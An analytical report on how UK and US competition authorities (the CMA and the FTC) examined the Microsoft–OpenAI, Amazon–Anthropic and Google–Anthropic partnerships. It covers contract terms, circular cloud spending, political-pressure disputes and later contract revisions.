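### Intellectual property and commercial deals

Microsoft held an exclusive licence to OpenAI's intellectual property, although OpenAI kept the same rights for itself. The licence did not cover artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI had publicly defined as a system that can do most economically valuable cognitive work at least as well as a human. The contracts also contained consent provisions. Early in the inquiry, both companies gave the CMA an account of how these provisions worked. The CMA then found "numerous instances" in their internal documents that it contrasted with this account. Both the account and the instances are redacted.

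Three examples remain partly readable in the published decision. In early 2023 OpenAI asked Microsoft about working with a company whose software competed with a Microsoft product. The collaboration did not go ahead, and the other company apparently built its own product using OpenAI's API. In late 2024 OpenAI chose not to pursue another opportunity, which the decision does not identify. Apple approached OpenAI in the first half of 2023 about putting ChatGPT features into its devices, and that deal went ahead.

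Microsoft told the CMA that the Apple partnership demonstrated OpenAI's independence. The law firm Macfarlanes took a similar view in its analysis of the case, *Open and shut?*, counting the Apple talks among the opportunities that might not suit Microsoft. But the CMA noted that Microsoft "seems to have been content" for the deal to proceed, so the partnership does not show that Microsoft lacked the power to stop a deal it opposed.

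OpenAI's decisions about its models and products are better evidence of its independence. It decided which models to develop. In August 2023 it launched ChatGPT Enterprise, which, according to Microsoft, directly targeted Microsoft's own business customers. In May 2024 it announced that ChatGPT would work with Google Drive as well as with Microsoft's competing storage service.

### OpenAI changes its account

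OpenAI told the CMA in December 2023 that Microsoft had neither control nor material influence over it, and that it alone decided which models to build and how to divide its resources between research, safety work and products. Its account was very different in September 2024, when it drew attention to Microsoft's position in relation to five critical inputs. It later gave examples of how Microsoft had used these potential sources of influence. The CMA's published decision does not name the inputs.

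OpenAI was not disinterested when it gave either account. In 2023 it had good reason to want the inquiry to end quickly. By the autumn of 2024 it was raising money from other investors, looking for more compute and planning a restructuring in which the size of Microsoft's stake was unsettled. A regulator's concern about Microsoft's power could have helped OpenAI in those negotiations, though the CMA does not say in its decision that OpenAI had this in mind. The internal documents are more reliable than either account, because most of them predate the inquiry or were not written for the CMA.

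### How much depended on the new terms?

The CMA asked whether Microsoft currently controlled OpenAI and found that the partnership "in its current form" did not qualify for review. It said it had reached this conclusion "particularly in light of recent developments" that made OpenAI less reliant on Microsoft for compute. It did not say what it would have concluded a year earlier, when Microsoft was still OpenAI's exclusive compute supplier and had the right to a board observer.

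The result might have been the same without the changes. Some of the best evidence of OpenAI's independence dates from 2023, including its dismissal of Altman without consulting Microsoft. But the CMA cited compute, new investors and deals with third parties as areas where OpenAI had acted against Microsoft's interests. The evidence for the first two comes largely from events from October 2024 onwards, so the changes clearly strengthened the case for closing the inquiry.

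Macfarlanes suggested that the companies may have changed some terms in response to the investigation. If so, the CMA influenced the terms without making a ruling. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to renegotiate, since it wanted much more compute.

Because the CMA found no change of control, it did not decide whether the deal passed a size test, whether it still had time to act, or whether the partnership harmed competition. Joel Bamford, its executive director for mergers, said nobody should read the decision as a "clean bill of health" (Landi, 2025, *Competition regulator will not investigate Microsoft partnership with OpenAI*).

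### The dispute over political pressure

The CMA reached its decision almost 15 months after it invited comments. The formal merger inquiry took up one day of that time, opening on 4 March 2025 and closing on 5 March, according to the CMA's *Microsoft / OpenAI partnership merger inquiry* (2023).

Critics noticed three steps the government had taken in the meantime, which Silicon UK's *CMA Drops Microsoft’s OpenAI Probe Amid Government Growth Focus* describes. On Christmas Eve 2024 the prime minister and two senior ministers wrote to regulators, including the CMA, telling them to remove barriers to economic growth. In January the government replaced the CMA's chair, Marcus Bokkerink, with Doug Gurr, a former head of Amazon's UK business. In February the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, set out a new "strategic steer" asking the CMA to be more agile and less risk-averse.

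Rosa Curling of the campaign group Foxglove told the BBC that the CMA had "sat on this decision for over a year" and then decided within weeks of Gurr's arrival that all was well (quoted in National Technology News, *UK competition regulator drops probe into Microsoft-OpenAI partnership*).

The CMA said this was because the case was complex and the companies kept changing the terms while it investigated. As Bamford warned, the CMA had not given the partnership a clean bill of health, which also answers part of Curling's charge.

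Curling's argument rests on timing, but the timing fits both explanations because the compute terms and the CMA's chair both changed in January 2025. The CMA had also declined to review either Anthropic deal in autumn 2024, before Gurr arrived. But a regulator under pressure can become cautious without being instructed to. Macfarlanes thought the facts supported the CMA's conclusion, but added that the authority may have been relieved to avoid a contentious review of a global technology deal when the government wanted growth and investment. That seems about right, though the published decision does not show whether relief played any part in the reasoning.

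### The contract after the inquiry

Microsoft and OpenAI rewrote their agreement twice in the next 14 months. The first revision came with OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025, when its for-profit arm became a public benefit corporation, a company that must pursue a stated public purpose as well as profit. Microsoft (2025) valued its stake at about $135 billion, or roughly 27%. Its earlier stake was 32.5%, excluding the effect of OpenAI's recent funding rounds.

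The companies also changed how they would determine whether OpenAI had reached AGI, the point at which some of Microsoft's rights would end. Previously OpenAI alone could decide (Fortune, 2025), but the new terms required an independent panel of experts to verify its claim.

In February 2026 Amazon, already a large investor in Anthropic, agreed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI. index.vn reported that OpenAI also added $100 billion to an existing $38 billion contract with Amazon's cloud business. Microsoft's exclusive rights were now an obstacle to OpenAI's expansion with Amazon. In an April memo, OpenAI's chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, complained that the Microsoft partnership limited the lab's reach among business customers. The CMA had described a similar problem a year earlier.

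On 27 April 2026 the two companies announced new terms that let OpenAI sell all its products on any cloud. In exchange, Microsoft would stop paying OpenAI a share of the revenue it makes from reselling OpenAI's products, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026). The table compares the main terms, using the companies' announcements for the two revisions.

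| | At the CMA's decision, March 2025 | From October 2025 | From April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New compute | Microsoft has right of first refusal | No such right; OpenAI commits to buy a further $250 billion of Azure services | Microsoft remains primary cloud partner |
| Sales through the API | Azure only | Azure only until AGI, except for US national security customers | Any cloud, though new products normally launch first on Azure |
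| Microsoft's licence | Exclusive, AGI excluded | Exclusive until AGI; rights to models and products run to 2032 and include later models | Non-exclusive, to 2032 |
| Revenue sharing | Each company pays the other | Continues until the panel verifies AGI | Only OpenAI pays, until 2030 and up to a cap |

These changes removed or weakened most of the means of influence the CMA had identified. It would be harder to argue in late 2026 than in March 2025 that Microsoft controls OpenAI, although Microsoft is still a major shareholder and a very large supplier. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reported that OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion of revenue in the quarter that ended in September 2026, about 11% of Microsoft's total and more than it made from Xbox.

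### Another route: the cloud market

Meanwhile, the CMA was examining the cloud providers' power without having to show that any deal was a merger. The communications regulator Ofcom referred the UK cloud market to the CMA in October 2023, and an independent inquiry group published its final decision on 31 July 2025 (CMA, *Cloud services market investigation*, 2023).

The group found that Microsoft and Amazon had significant market power. Together they took as much as 70% of UK customers' cloud spending, according to National Technology News' *CMA finds Amazon and Microsoft harming competition in UK cloud market*. Customers found it hard to switch or combine providers, partly because they had to pay egress fees to move their data out of a cloud. Microsoft also licensed its business software in ways that made it harder for Amazon and Google to compete. AI's effect on competition between clouds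 was still limited, but the group expected it to grow.

It recommended that the CMA prioritise investigating whether both companies should have strategic market status. This designation, under the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, lets the CMA set binding rules for a powerful company's conduct in a particular digital activity.

The CMA's board chose a milder course on 31 March 2026. The CMA said in a press release that Microsoft and Amazon were taking steps to lower egress fees and make their clouds work better with others, and that it would review their progress in six months. It would also investigate Microsoft's business software, including Windows, Word and the Copilot assistant, but it opened no such investigation into either company's cloud business. Gurr took no part in the board's decision.

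Macfarlanes, in *CMA decision to shelve cloud services SMS investigations raises questions*, called the decision a "surprise move" and expected people to ask whether the CMA was underusing its new powers. Tech Policy Press pointed out that the commitments were not binding. They reach customers sooner than rules written in a separate process after a designation, but they leave the CMA with less recourse if the companies do too little.

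By October 2026 the CMA thought both companies could do more to help customers switch providers and use several clouds. In November it began gathering evidence on some technical obstacles, according to its *Business software and cloud services* (2026). Amazon has still not been designated in the UK for its cloud business.

On 16 October 2026 the CMA proposed to give Microsoft strategic market status in business software. The CMA's *Proposed decision* (2026) sets a deadline of 13 February 2027 for the final decision. A designation could let the CMA address Microsoft's software licensing in the cloud and whether rival AI products can work properly inside Microsoft's programs, without having to prove that Microsoft controls OpenAI.

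## What did the US Federal Trade Commission find in the contracts?

The three partnerships gave the cloud providers more than a financial stake. FTC staff found that both labs had promised to spend billions of dollars on their investors' clouds. Several contracts also let the investor use the lab's technology or limited the lab's dealings with other clouds. The staff did not decide whether any of this harmed competition, and the two Republican commissioners objected to the part of the report that discussed how it might.

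In its January 2024 orders, the FTC asked each company for its contracts and its reasons for signing them. It also asked about each company's influence over its partner's decisions on products, prices and staff. The companies had to provide their own analyses of how the deals would affect competition, documents about exclusivity and the supply of cloud computing, and whatever they had given other governments looking into the same matters. Staff published their report on 17 January 2025, three days before Donald Trump's inauguration, after all five commissioners had voted to release it.

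The FTC report names the companies when it draws on public information. When staff relied on confidential documents, they usually wrote "at least one partnership" and blacked out names and numbers, so readers can tell that a term existed but not whose it was. The phrase can also cover more than one partnership. For example, staff wrote that at least one partnership let the cloud provider's executives advise the lab, but the CMA's published decisions show that Amazon and Google both had such rights at Anthropic.

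### Why the companies did not have to notify the deals

The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976 requires companies to notify the FTC and the Department of Justice of certain large acquisitions before completing them. Whether a buyer must file depends on what it gets as well as on the price. The Act covers shares that carry votes for directors, but not non-voting shares or ordinary loans. An investor who buys notes that can convert into voting shares has to file only before converting them. If the target is a limited liability company, the buyer must file only if it gains control, which means a right to at least half the company's profits, or to at least half its assets if it closes.

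Amazon's notes from Anthropic could convert only into non-voting shares, and Google's Anthropic shares had no votes. Based on the public terms, neither company therefore needed to file for its stake. Filings are confidential, so outsiders cannot check whether either company filed anyway. Microsoft invested in a limited liability company, OpenAI Global, and did not report the deal because the investment did not amount to control, according to Fortune (2024).

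Rebecca Kelly Slaughter, then one of the FTC's three Democratic commissioners, criticised the companies for structuring their deals to avoid notification. Avoiding notification may have been one motive, but a lab that wants to stay independent also has good reason to sell non-voting shares.

The gap in the rules was already visible in 2021, when an FTC study found 616 unreported acquisitions by Google, Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Microsoft over about a decade. Of these, 94 were above the size threshold but went unreported for other reasons. US agencies can still challenge an unreported acquisition years later, whereas the CMA normally has four months. But the FTC lost the chance to examine the deals before the companies completed them.

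### What the contracts contained

The table shows how widely each term applied, using the staff's wording where the details are confidential.

| Term | Partnerships | What is known |
|---|---|---|
| Equity or profit rights | All three | Amazon and Google hold non-voting shares; a reported cap of $92 billion limits Microsoft's profits from OpenAI |
| Revenue sharing | All three in press reports; documents confirm several | Can include sales through the lab's own API |
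| Consultation rights | At least one; both Anthropic deals, according to the CMA | Executives may advise the lab |
| Advance notice of important decisions | At least one | Details redacted |
| Limits on dealings with other companies | Several | Strictest for OpenAI, whose only cloud provider was Microsoft |
| Parity on model releases | At least one | The lab cannot favour its own sales channel |
| Cloud spending commitments | All three | At least $4 billion to Amazon and $3 billion to Google; "billions" to Microsoft |
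| Access to models and know-how | Several | Includes some rights to test or sell the technology |
| Exchange of engineers | At least one | Staff may work mainly at the partner company |
| Financial data | At least one | A contract required the lab to share it |
| Joint chip design | At least two | Amazon with Anthropic, Microsoft with OpenAI |

The parity clause is the least familiar of these terms. As staff described it, a lab had to launch a new model on its partner's cloud no later than on its own service, and could not offer its direct customers a substantially better one. A lab would normally be free to release a model through its own API first, or to keep the best version for direct customers. One cloud provider wrote that it had also sought parity on features, prices, marketing and the pay of the lab's salespeople. The clause benefits businesses that already use the partner's cloud,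 since they do not have to wait for new models, but it takes away one of the few ways a lab can persuade customers to buy from it directly.

Board ties could also give investors influence. Besides Microsoft's observer seat at OpenAI, staff noted that one person had sat on both companies' boards for more than three years. That person was Reid Hoffman, who left OpenAI's board in 2023.

The most far-reaching terms covered technology. Cloud providers could obtain model specifications, development methods and, in some partnerships, the right to use the results commercially. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said publicly that his company could continue the work if OpenAI disappeared, because it had the rights, people, computing power and data.

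Two internal documents suggest that this access could affect competition in opposite ways. One provider described its partnership as a "bridge" until its own model was competitive. Customers would then have another strong model to choose from. At a meeting, a provider's executives agreed that it made no sense to spend twice on generative AI when they had already invested in a lab. A provider that follows this reasoning may never build a competing model.

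The partners also shared information through staff and routine reports. One company described engineers who worked inside its partner as "the primary vehicle" for transferring technical knowledge. One cloud provider saw weekly figures on its partner's revenue, and at least one could see how many customers used its partner's API.

Joint chip design let labs ask for hardware that suited their models, and one participant estimated that its feedback had improved the chips' performance for the price. At least one cloud provider pursued joint design partly to make sure that a major lab was not training its models only on a competitor's chips.

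In return, the labs got technical support from the cloud providers' engineers and discounts, some of which were significantly larger than certain advertised ones. Advertised discounts could already be large. Google, for example, publicly offered about 56% off some AI chips to customers who committed for three years. FTC staff did not know what discounts other large customers had negotiated privately, so they could not say whether the labs' terms were unusual.

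### Circular spending

FTC staff used the term "circular spending" for the labs' duty to spend much of the investment on the investor's own cloud. The clearest example is Amazon's first investment in Anthropic. Amazon agreed in September 2023 to invest up to $4 billion. According to press reports, Anthropic committed to spending $4 billion on Amazon's cloud over the next five years, an average of $800 million a year.

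How much did the stake really cost Amazon? The answer depends on what it costs to provide the cloud services, which Amazon does not publish. Suppose, purely as an assumption, that each dollar of service costs Amazon 60 cents:

1. Amazon pays Anthropic $4 billion.
2. Anthropic pays it back over five years for cloud services.
3. Providing those services costs Amazon $2.4 billion.
4. Amazon has spent $2.4 billion after its cloud revenue, and it still owns a stake for which it paid $4 billion.

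If each dollar of service cost 80 cents, the figure would be $3.2 billion. Both calculations leave out tax and the fact that Amazon pays first and collects later.

Even this overstates the benefit if Amazon would have earned the $1.6 billion margin without investing. Anthropic might have bought the same services anyway, and Amazon could quite likely have sold the capacity to someone else at the same price while chips were scarce.

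For Anthropic, the arrangement is close to paying for compute with shares. But the company has committed to spending $4 billion with one supplier, even if another cloud becomes cheaper or better.

Documents from several companies suggested that they saw a link between their investments and their cloud contracts, although at least one company said publicly that it kept the two decisions apart, with one team choosing investments and another negotiating cloud contracts. One cloud provider listed the chance of a large cloud commitment first among the strategic reasons for its partnership. According to another document, the provider's risk was limited because it could rent the equipment to others or use it itself if the lab ran out of money.

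A supplier financing its customer is not inherently improper. The commitment could harm competition if it keeps so much business away from other clouds that they struggle to grow, but the staff had no data from those clouds.

### Three areas to watch

Section 5 of the report discusses how the partnerships might affect competition. Staff described these effects as possibilities, since a proper analysis would need facts from companies outside the study.

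**Access to compute and talent.** A cloud provider that owns part of one lab gains when that lab does well, so it might keep scarce chips from the lab's competitors. The documents show that chips were scarce. According to an FTC blog post about the study, an employee at one provider complained that "scarce GPU resources are being disproportionately used by a few large customers". (GPUs are the most common accelerator chips.) The employee thought steep discounts were encouraging these customers to hoard. In 2023, one provider wrote that it could not serve a growing number of start-ups that needed short bursts of capacity but could not sign long contracts.

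Staff did not know whether the start-ups' position had since improved. The documents do not show that anyone withheld chips to protect a partner. In a shortage, big customers with long contracts tend to crowd out small ones, whether or not the supplier owns shares in the big customers.

There is less evidence on talent. One company wrote that only a few groups in the world understood how to train a large language model, and FTC staff asked whether partnerships might concentrate people with this expertise in a few firms. But the staff's main examples came from other deals, such as Microsoft's hiring from Inflection and Google's hiring from the chatbot company Character.ai.

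**Switching costs.** Technology, like spending commitments and exclusivity, can keep a lab with its investor. Amazon's and Google's own AI chips are available only through their clouds, and software written for one type of chip may not work on another. To switch clouds, a lab that has built its systems around Amazon's chips would therefore have to rewrite some of its code as well as move its data.

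To show how long moving to another cloud can take, FTC staff pointed to OpenAI, which agreed to move to Microsoft's cloud in July 2019. A change to its public code in December 2020, 17 months later, was labelled "move to azure". This is weak evidence because the code was for GPT-2, a 2019 model, and someone may have put off a small job. The contracts are stronger evidence, although staff could not tell whether the labs could have got the same money and compute on looser terms.

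The documents provide the strongest evidence on sensitive information. One cloud provider wrote that it risked falling behind if it waited for its own models to mature, and that working with its partner would help it learn faster. Another document called a partnership a "multi-year crystal ball into the future needs of AI infrastructure". At least one provider planned to train its own models on its partner's output, and one company wrote about the risk of cloud providers "cloning" their partners' research.

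The cloud providers may also learn about other labs. All three run platforms that sell many companies' models alongside their own, and at least one used data about customers' model choices to make business decisions. Staff said further study was needed to determine how important these advantages are, including study of what cloud providers without such partnerships could learn in other ways.

### The commissioners' disagreement

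Ferguson (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, supported publishing the report because Congress and the public deserved to know how the partnerships worked. But he dissented from Section 5, which he regarded as speculation. He argued that the study, which had taken less than a year and covered only three deals between five companies, could not support broad conclusions about the AI industry or even the partnerships themselves. He wrote that readers should skip the section or read it with "tremendous skepticism".

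Melissa Holyoak joined this statement and wrote her own, which Ferguson joined. In *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, Holyoak (2025) said the report left no doubt that Google, Amazon and Microsoft had significant roles in shaping AI markets. She suggested that future work examine a different question, whether contracts between such companies contain terms that restrict free speech in the products people use.

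Ferguson is right that three deals cannot show what partnerships do to the industry. The FTC looked only at the largest partnerships and did not ask competing labs, other cloud providers or customers for evidence. To find out whether partnerships deprive start-ups of chips, it would need to know what start-ups had asked for, what they were offered, and whether they did better with cloud providers that had no partner lab. The staff largely agreed, writing that an analysis of the effects on competition was beyond the scope of the report.

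Parts of the section are still worth reading. Some of its claims are about what can happen inside a partnership, and one well-documented case is enough to support a claim of that kind. The evidence that cloud providers received sensitive information is therefore not speculative, even though there were only three deals. The further claim that this information weakened competition is speculation, as staff acknowledged.

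Ferguson's criticism applies better to comments by Lina Khan, then the FTC's chair. She said in the FTC press release that the report showed how partnerships can "create lock-in, deprive start-ups of key AI inputs", but the staff had not identified a start-up that lost access to chips because of a partnership. Holyoak's own suggestion about free speech had even less support in the report, which does not address whether the contracts contained such terms.

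### The Microsoft investigation

Ferguson replaced Khan as chair on 20 January 2025 and inherited an investigation that could go much further than the study. In November 2024, the FTC had opened an antitrust investigation of Microsoft's cloud computing, software licensing, cybersecurity and AI businesses (Fortune, 2024). It sent the company a demand for information hundreds of pages long. Holmes reported in *Microsoft’s AI Software Sales, OpenAI Deal Targeted by FTC Probe* that the OpenAI deal was among the targets.

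Most of the questions concerned software licences, especially whether Microsoft makes it harder or more expensive to run Windows and Office on competing clouds. About a third were about AI. Bloomberg's *FTC Ratchets Up Microsoft Probe, Queries Rivals on Cloud, AI* (2026) reported that the AI questions reflected a concern that Microsoft had removed a potential competitor by cancelling some of its own AI work after investing in OpenAI.

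This resembles the staff report's example of executives who saw no point in spending twice, though staff did not name the company. Staff did not include the loss of a cloud provider's own models among their three areas to watch. That loss may be a more promising basis for a case than those three, because the FTC could compare Microsoft's plans before and after the investment instead of predicting how Microsoft might treat other labs. The agency would still have to show that the cancelled work had a realistic chance of producing a competitive model.

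The investigation was active in early 2026. The FTC had recently sent demands to at least half a dozen of Microsoft's competitors, in which it also asked about Microsoft's bundling of AI and security software into Windows and Office. As of 13 February 2026, the agency had not decided whether to bring a case.

ChatGPT users have also sued Microsoft, arguing that it undermined OpenAI by forcing the lab to use only Microsoft's cloud. A federal judge in California dismissed their antitrust claim but refused to send the rest of the dispute to arbitration, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed*.

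### Google's stake in Anthropic

The most direct threat to any of the partnerships came from a case about internet search. In August 2024 a federal court ruled that Google had illegally maintained its search monopoly. The Department of Justice had brought the case with a group of states, and its first proposed remedies, in November 2024, could have forced Google to sell its stakes in AI companies, including Anthropic, Verdict reported. The proposal aimed to strengthen competition in search, where AI chatbots might become an alternative to Google.

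Anthropic objected in February 2025, arguing that a forced sale would lower its market value and make it harder to develop new products, according to the law firm Mintz (2025). That would strengthen its much larger rivals, causing the kind of harm the government wanted to prevent. Anthropic had an interest in avoiding the sale, but the government came to share some of its concern. On 7 March 2025 the Department of Justice (2025) told the court that it no longer wanted Google to sell its AI investments. Evidence gathered for the remedies hearing had pointed to a risk of unintended consequences for the AI industry.

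The department instead proposed that Google notify it of future AI investments. This requirement could cover deals that ordinary notification rules don't, including purchases of non-voting shares like Google's in Anthropic.

In its remedies ruling of 2 September 2025, the court refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser and rejected a proposal that might have required a later sale of the Android operating system, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Court Endorses Behavioral Remedies, Rejects Structural Relief* (2025). It restricted Google's conduct instead, for example by banning certain exclusive contracts. The government had already dropped its request that Google sell its AI investments, so Google kept its stake in Anthropic.
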